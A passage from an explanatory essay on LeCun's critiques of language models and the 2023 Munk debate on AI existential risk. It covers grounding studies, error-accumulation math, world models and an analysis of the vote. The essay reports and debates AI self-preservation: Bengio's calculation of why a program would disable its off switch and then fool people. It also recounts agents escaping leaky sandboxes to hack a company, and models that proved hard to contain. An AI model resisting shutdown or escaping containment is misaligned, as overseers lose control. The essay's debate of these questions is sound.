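| GPT-3.5 | No | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | Yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | No | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The two text-only models failed on every sensory and movement rating, as the yes side would predict. Xu and colleagues also found that models with visual training came closer to people on vision-related ratings. But Gemini, which had visual training, did not reach the human level on any sensory rating. GPT-4 also differs from GPT-3.5 in more than its visual training, so its advantage could have other causes.

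These models are from 2023, and a poor rating doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites later work in which further training on a sample of the human ratings substantially improved a model's performance. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) reports that merely asking a text-only model to "see" or "hear" as it writes moves its internal representations closer to those of models trained on images or sound.

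*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) shows most clearly the gap between what models can report and what they use. The researchers gave 21 models 293 abstract nouns, words like "justice" that don't name anything you can point at, and asked for four associations with each. When people think about "art", they may recall a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. The researchers sorted the models' answers into four categories: sensation and movement, inner states and emotion, social life, and mere word association. They then measured how well the mix of categories for each word matched the mix in people's associations.

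The best model reached a correlation of about 0.38, where 1 is a perfect match. Two groups of people would correlate with each other at about 0.97. In a second experiment with 235 abstract words, the figures were about 0.37 and 0.92. The models relied too heavily on word associations and mentioned emotions and inner states too rarely. They also resembled one another more than they resembled people, and larger models were not reliably closer to the human pattern.

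When Chlapanis and colleagues asked the models to rate words on such dimensions instead, the best came within about 0.1 of the human correlation, and larger models did better. So the models had much of the information but didn't use it as people do when answering freely. The strongest models in the study, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, can process images, but this evidently didn't make their answers about art resemble people's, which is a problem for a simple version of the yes side. Evidence from brain scans is also mixed. *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?* (2026) describes earlier comparisons in which models with vision sometimes matched human brain activity better and text-only models sometimes did.

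In *Language writ large*, written as a dialogue with ChatGPT, Harnad still maintains that LLMs completely lack sensorimotor grounding. He suggests that they do so well without it because human language itself imposes constraints at a large enough scale.

### LeCun's error argument

LeCun also had a case against LLMs that doesn't depend on the senses at all. He posted it on Twitter after the debate, with the slides of his opening statement, in a thread that the Japanese wiki page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces. The possible answers of an autoregressive model form a branching tree, and only some of the branches are correct. Let *e* be the probability that any given token leaves the correct branches. If the errors are independent and there is no way back, the probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is

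P(correct) = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

If *e* is 0.01, an answer of 100 tokens has about a 37% chance of being right, and one of 1,000 tokens has about a 0.004% chance. Cutting *e* to 0.0001 raises the chance for 1,000 tokens to 90%, but for 10,000 tokens it is only 37%. LeCun accepted that training could make *e* smaller, but in his Harvard slides he called the problem "not fixable" without a major redesign.

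The algebra is correct, but the assumptions are doubtful. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) notes that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption. The assumption that a model can't recover from an error is even more doubtful. In the LessWrong forum discussion *Contra LeCun on Autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a commenter pointed out that a model reasoning step by step can write down a wrong answer, notice the mistake and correct it. In that case the chance of error rises and then falls, which the formula doesn't allow.

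If *e* stays at 0.01 but each token after the reasoning goes wrong has a probability *c* of 0.1 of correcting it, the chance of being on a correct branch settles at *c*/(*c* + *e*), or about 91%, however long the answer gets. These numbers are illustrative, and *c* is zero for a model that never detects its mistakes.

Another commenter in the same discussion defended a subtler version of LeCun's argument, in which a model trained to imitate text has no examples of how to recover once its output drifts away from its training data. This commenter had played chess against GPT-4, which made good legal moves for a long stretch, then lost track of the board and proposed three illegal moves in a row. The commenter thought models could recover from grammatical slips, because the internet is full of small slips followed by correct sentences, but expected them to have the most trouble with work such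 as scientific papers, where people don't do their thinking in public.

That was a reasonable guess in 2023, but it has held up poorly. One false step can ruin a mathematical proof, yet AI systems now produce long, correct ones. This shows that mistakes need not accumulate, though not that the model alone makes none, since a proof checker can supply corrections. LeCun's Harvard slides from March 2024 list reasoning, planning and maths among the things autoregressive LLMs were not good for.

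### The five-year forecast and the alternative

At the NYU debate, LeCun forecast that in five years nobody "in their right mind" would use autoregressive models. He made a similar five-year forecast that June, so the deadlines are March and June 2028. The earlier forecast looks very likely to fail, with a little over fifteen months left. LeCun told Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, that today's models are useful and have a market, though he denied that they lead to human-level intelligence. TNW's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports his complaint that everyone in Silicon Valley works on the same language-model recipe.

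LeCun might reply that people now use more than a bare LLM. *Summary of Yann LeCun's talk at Northeastern* (bitdribble, 2023) records him as saying in May 2023 that the models can't plan their answers, but that this applies to "the auto-regressive LLMs themselves". Developers have since added long chains of reasoning, search and other tools. But the model underneath still writes one token after another, which is the feature he expected people to abandon. He hasn't withdrawn his criticism. He called such models "doomed" again at NYU in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, and he told a full hall at Brown that "AI sucks", according to the university's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

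He wants instead a world model, which predicts how the state of the world will change, including in response to an action. In 2017 he hoped to build one by predicting video frames, using adversarial training to fix the blur in the predictions. In his 2024 slides, he recommends giving up on generating images altogether and using a joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). One network turns what the machine has seen so far into an abstract summary, another does the same for what comes next, and a third is trained to predict the later summary from the earlier one. A summary of a street can omit the leaves on the trees, so the machine doesn't have to predict how each one will move.

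However, the networks could make perfect but useless predictions by giving every scene the same summary. LeCun proposes training them to keep as much information in the summaries as they can while still making the future predictable. The machine can then plan by predicting where several courses of action lead and choosing the one that best meets its objectives. It would plan at several levels. For example, getting from NYU to Paris requires reaching the airport, which requires taking a taxi, which requires going down to the street.

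LeCun is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), a company he founded in Paris to build world models, in what TNW calls a $1 billion bet. Computer scientist Eric Xing shares the goal of building world models but disagrees with LeCun's method. In a 2026 debate published in French Tech Journal's *What does it mean for AI to understand the world?*, Xing argued for a design that still reconstructs what the machine observes, as a check on its abstract predictions. LeCun told the American Academy of Arts & Sciences in a 2026 interview that he had concentrated on video because he believed a system that could learn from it could do everything, but that learning from video had turned out to be much harder than learning from text.

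## Does AI threaten human existence, and did the Munk audience change its mind?

At the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, LeCun presented his proposal for machines that predict and plan, describing it as a way to keep AI under control. He and Mitchell opposed the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat", and Tegmark and Bengio supported it. Griffiths, the moderator, had interviewed all four beforehand for The Hub. The fullest written record of what they said on stage is Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a machine-made summary that paraphrases the speakers and sometimes garbles their names.

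On stage, Griffiths used the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which could cover even a future where people survive but machines run everything permanently.

### The case for the motion

Tegmark described three ways AI could lead to disaster, first in his interview and again on stage. One is rogue AI, a system that relentlessly pursues a goal that doesn't match human goals. It could do harm without malice, just as people who cut down rainforest for money have wiped out species that lived there as a by-product. The second is malicious use, since an AI that always obeys its owner is no safer if the owner wants to kill as many people as possible. The third is competition. Companies that replace their workers with AI beat those that don't, companies with AI chief executives beat those with human ones, and the same happens to armies and governments. People end up neither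 in control nor needed, even if nobody attacks anyone.

In his stage speech, he added that trial and error wouldn't be enough because the "blast radius" of technology had grown from rocks to bombs to nuclear weapons. Engineers can make a weak technology safe by fixing whatever goes wrong, but with superhuman AI they might not survive the first serious mistake.

In MLST's *Munk Debate on AI Commentary*, Tim Scarfe and David Foster objected that Tegmark gave no credible mechanism for extinction. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, grants in *Why I am not worried about Superintelligent machines killing us all* that a superintelligent machine will exist, but questions why it would kill everyone. He argues that doing so would be difficult, that there are far more resources off Earth than on it, and that a patient machine wouldn't destroy things it might need later. A machine that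 upgrades itself would also face the problem of controlling its own successor, which might slow it down.

These are decent arguments against a war with the machines, but they hardly address the competition route. On stage, the opponents answered that people had adapted to writing and calculators without losing control of their lives. The other side replied that when engines replaced muscles, people could move to mental work, but superhuman AI would leave them no other work to move to. That reply holds only if machines become better than people at nearly everything.

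Bengio put misuse first. He told The Hub that once many people had easy access to AI smarter than themselves, it was "almost certain" that someone, through malice or confusion, would give it instructions that could lead to catastrophe. Mitchell answered on stage that terrorists can already find out how to make weapons online, and that an attack on that scale would have to get past many layers of protection. LeCun answered that the good people are more numerous and would have more powerful AI. He conceded that the attacker sometimes has the advantage, but saw no reason to assume this for AI in general. Defenders against an engineered virus, though, might have to succeed every time.

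Bengio's other argument was that self-preservation is a useful subgoal for almost any goal. Suppose a program finishes its task 90% of the time if it keeps running, but has a 20% chance of being switched off first. Its chance of success is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. If it can disable the off switch, that rises to 90%. The calculation is the same whether the task is curing a disease or selling shoes, so a program that picks the most likely way to succeed will disable the switch unless its designers have given it a reason not to. Bengio added in his interview that such a system might then try to control its environment, including people, by pleasing or fooling them.

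This argument shows that the behaviour makes sense for many goals, but not how often it will appear in systems people actually build. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023) drew a long discussion of this point. One commenter accepted that a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal, but thought this was weak evidence of danger because developers might find it fairly easy to train in good ones. Bengio thought it was hard, citing more than a decade of research suggesting that the goals people write down for a machine tend to differ from what they intend.

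He had started to worry only in the previous few months. He told The Hub that he changed his mind because the recent advances "were not even scientific advances" but the result of more computing and more data. If scaling alone could do so much, the missing part, which he called System 2, might be only a few years off, though it might also take decades. He didn't think GPT-4 was dangerous by itself. LeCun pointed out in his own interview that every exponential eventually levels off, although he admitted that this one had lasted longer than expected.

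### The case against

LeCun mainly argued that AI safety is an engineering problem. Before the debate, he said that asking in 2023 how to make human-level AI safe was like asking in 1930 how to make turbojets safe, because the technology hadn't been invented yet. On stage, he said developers would start with a machine about as smart as a mouse, check that it behaved well, and only then build a smarter one. The machine would plan its actions to meet set objectives within safety constraints, and its designers would build in something like empathy.

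He also denied that intelligence brings a wish to dominate. He said this wish evolved in social species with hierarchies, such as chimpanzees and baboons, but not in orangutans. This is an objection to the science-fiction fear of robots that want to dominate, but not to Bengio's argument, in which a machine resists being switched off so that it can finish its task.

Before the debate, LeCun acknowledged to The Hub that his safe design was only an idea. Nobody had built it, so "we don't know if it works," he said. A sceptic about AI doom who commented on von Wendt's Effective Altruism Forum post thought LeCun had argued well but might have misled the audience a little by not telling them his plan was speculative.

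If AI couldn't be made safe, LeCun said in the interview, "we're just not going to build it." He cited nuclear-powered cars and Project Orion, an American plan for a nuclear-powered rocket. Engineers gave up both as too dangerous. But engineers did build nuclear weapons, because governments wanted them. Tegmark told Griffiths that drug companies had also asked for trust, and that governments stopped trusting them after scandals in which medicines killed people. Bengio replied on stage that anyone who proposes a solution has admitted there is a problem. He compared AI companies to the fossil fuel industry, whose profits depended on things that harmed everyone else. Even Gans, who sided with LeCun before and after the debate, wrote that LeCun had made him "very nervous" about trusting the scientists, though Gans's own worries were about the shorter term.

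Mitchell had argued a similar case in February 2021, when she debated the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the Munk podcast about whether "the quest for true AI" was a great existential risk (CHAI, *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates*, 2021).

In her 2023 interview she said that AI systems had "no agency of their own" and no desires, and that people project both onto anything that talks. Her example was a newspaper report that GPT-4 had hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out bots, and had lied to him. She looked into the story and found that GPT-4 couldn't access the web, and that a person had suggested hiring someone and typed everything in.

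On stage she attacked what she called the fallacy of dumb superintelligence. Her example was a machine that is asked to fix climate change and does so by getting rid of people. She argued that a machine smarter than people in every way would understand that nobody meant this. Von Wendt replied under his post that a machine could understand what people want without caring about it, just as people know quite well what pigs and cows want and treat them badly anyway.

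She argued that modern societies are resilient because they have many institutions and technologies that protect them against a sudden shock. That argument is weaker against a slow loss of control, which has no single shock to absorb. When Griffiths raised that possibility with her before the debate, she answered instead that AI wouldn't become capable and autonomous enough in the near future. History supported her, because researchers in the 1950s and 1960s had also expected superintelligent machines. Bengio replied on stage that this time there was clear evidence of progress.

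Mitchell also argued that talk of extinction distracts people from disinformation, bias and lost jobs. It may, but that doesn't affect whether the motion is true, and such talk wouldn't be a distraction if AI had a one-in-ten chance of ending civilisation.

### A motion without a date

The motion mentioned no date or particular technology, so a danger 50 years away, from a kind of AI nobody has yet invented, would be enough to make it true. Yet the speakers spent much of the evening on how soon superhuman AI might arrive and whether LLMs would lead to it. These entries come from a table in which von Wendt, who supported the motion and admitted his bias, summarised the speakers' positions.

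| Speaker | Superhuman AI in the foreseeable future? | Chance of an existential catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tegmark | Yes | Over 10% |
| Bengio | Yes, in 5 to 20 years | No figure |
| LeCun | Yes, but important parts are missing | About that of an asteroid wiping people out |
| Mitchell | No | Negligible |

Von Wendt first gave Bengio's figure for catastrophe as 10–50%. Bengio corrected him in the comments, saying that the estimate was for superhuman AI and came from a show of hands by researchers at a workshop, most of whom knew little about AI safety.

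LeCun and Mitchell both argued against the motion, but they disagreed on the main factual question. LeCun thought that human-level machines were coming and that engineers would make them safe, but he didn't think they would come from autoregressive LLMs, which he expected to disappear within five years. Mitchell's main reason for calm was that she thought such machines were a long way off, in which case LeCun's safety plan could wait. If LeCun was right, that reason was wrong. People who voted against the motion might have believed either of them.

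The word "poses" was also ambiguous. Tegmark told the audience at the end that they needn't be certain to vote yes, because any chance above zero made AI an existential threat. LeCun's asteroid comparison implies a chance of about one in 100 million, according to a figure that von Wendt attributes to Tegmark. Mitchell gave no number, but her side granted that the risk wasn't zero, so by Tegmark's standard all four speakers should have voted for the motion.

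### Counting the vote

The side that gains audience support wins a debate of this kind, even if most of the audience still disagrees with it. *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) studied 108 debates in an American series with the same rule. In 30% of them, the changes in the two sides' shares of the audience vote differed by less than ten percentage points. The researchers could pick the winner about 65% of the time from patterns in the discussion, such as how often a side took up its opponents' points, without judging whether the arguments were sound.

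In Toronto, 67% voted for the motion at the start and 33% against. When asked, 92% said they might change their minds, which Griffiths called extraordinary. The voting page failed at the end, so Griffiths asked for a show of hands, declared a draw for now, and promised to email every ticket buyer a ballot within 24 hours. Von Wendt counted the hands he could see behind the stage in the video and got almost a tie.

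He then reported a result of 61% to 39%, which he had seen at the end of the video. A commenter later found 64% to 36% on the organisers' updated page, so the earlier figure may have been an early count. Munk Debates records a three-point swing and a win for the opponents, while Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* puts their gain at 4%. Rounding could explain the difference. For example, 67.4% and 63.6% would round to 67% and 64%, which are three points apart, but the unrounded gap is 3.8 points, or about four.

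Three or four points may mean very little. Nobody has published the number of emailed votes, so suppose there were 1,000 independent votes each time. The standard error of the change, which is the typical size of a difference due to chance alone, is

√(0.67 × 0.33/1,000 + 0.64 × 0.36/1,000) ≈ 0.021

or about two points. If opinion hadn't moved at all, chance would still produce a swing of three points or more, in one direction or the other, about one time in six.

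But many of the same people presumably voted twice, so the two votes weren't independent, and whether chance could explain the change depends on how many people switched each way. If 30 people in 1,000 moved to the no side and nobody moved to the yes side, chance is a very poor explanation, because random switches should go both ways. If 230 moved to no and 200 moved to yes, the net change is also 30, but random switching by 430 people would produce a gap that large about one time in seven.

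The published figures can't distinguish these cases. Munk Debates (2023) nevertheless announced that only 3% of the audience "changed their opinions". If the same people voted both times, 3% is roughly the smallest share who could have switched. The true share could be many times larger, so the result doesn't show that the 92% were wrong about themselves.

The bigger side also has more people to lose, as Robert Wiblin pointed out in the comments on von Wendt's post. If one person in ten on each side switches, support falls from 67% to 63.6%, which rounds to the published result, even though the two sides are equally persuasive.

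Different response rates among supporters and opponents could have had the same effect without anybody changing their mind. An attendee warned in the same discussion that the people who managed to vote at the end might not be representative. If 50% of the motion's opponents but only 44% of its supporters returned their emailed ballots, the result would be 64% in favour even if 67% of the audience still supported the motion.

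We can safely conclude only that a majority of those who voted supported the motion both times. A Quinnipiac poll in September 2026 found 73% of Americans somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026). The poll and the vote aren't directly comparable, though their numbers are similar, because a person can be somewhat concerned about a possibility without agreeing that the threat exists, and people who buy tickets to a debate about AI aren't a representative sample of the public.

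### The arguments in 2026

Mitchell's claim about agency is now a poor description of what AI systems can do. Companies run agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents autonomously hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). In the CAPTCHA story, by contrast, a person had done everything for GPT-4. The hack doesn't show that the agents wanted anything, and Mitchell may still be right that AI systems have no desires. But Bengio's argument requires only a system that pursues a goal and can act on it. Still, a break-in at one company is very far from the end of civilisation, and it doesn't refute Mitchell's argument about resilience.

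LeCun told Forlini that the agents had done "exactly what they've been asked to do", and that such incidents were "totally preventable". He blamed sandboxes, the closed environments that should have contained the agents, for being "leaky and horribly designed". This fits his view that safety is an engineering problem, but it fits less well with his assurances to Griffiths in 2023 that early systems would stay in a sandbox and that dangerous machines wouldn't come about "just because we are careless". Tegmark and Bengio had never denied that careful people could prevent accidents, but they doubted that companies in a hurry would be careful enough.

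Later reporting also casts doubt on LeCun's claim that people won't build what they can't make safe. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Both companies had found such models hard to contain or control in tests, so they had built them before knowing how to make them safe. LeCun could reply that holding back a dangerous product is the restraint he predicted, and some of the employees think the problem is fixable. But staff were also debating whether to keep using such models internally, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

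LeCun has kept his conclusion but changed one of his reasons. In 2023 he told The Hub that autoregressive LLMs were "intrinsically unsafe" and that this was one reason to abandon them. In Seoul in October 2026 he said that developers can fine-tune LLMs not to give dangerous answers (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He called an AI takeover science fiction and said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. He still expected progress to be gradual, with no sudden arrival of a machine that could rule over people.

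Bengio and Hinton remain deeply worried, and LeCun is the only one of the three Turing Award winners who isn't, according to Forlini. LeCun now also criticizes people who give the warnings, and called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "deluded". Mitchell said in 2023 that it was "great marketing" for a company to claim that its AI could destroy humanity, but in 2026 LeCun called such talk "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", because it had terrified the public.
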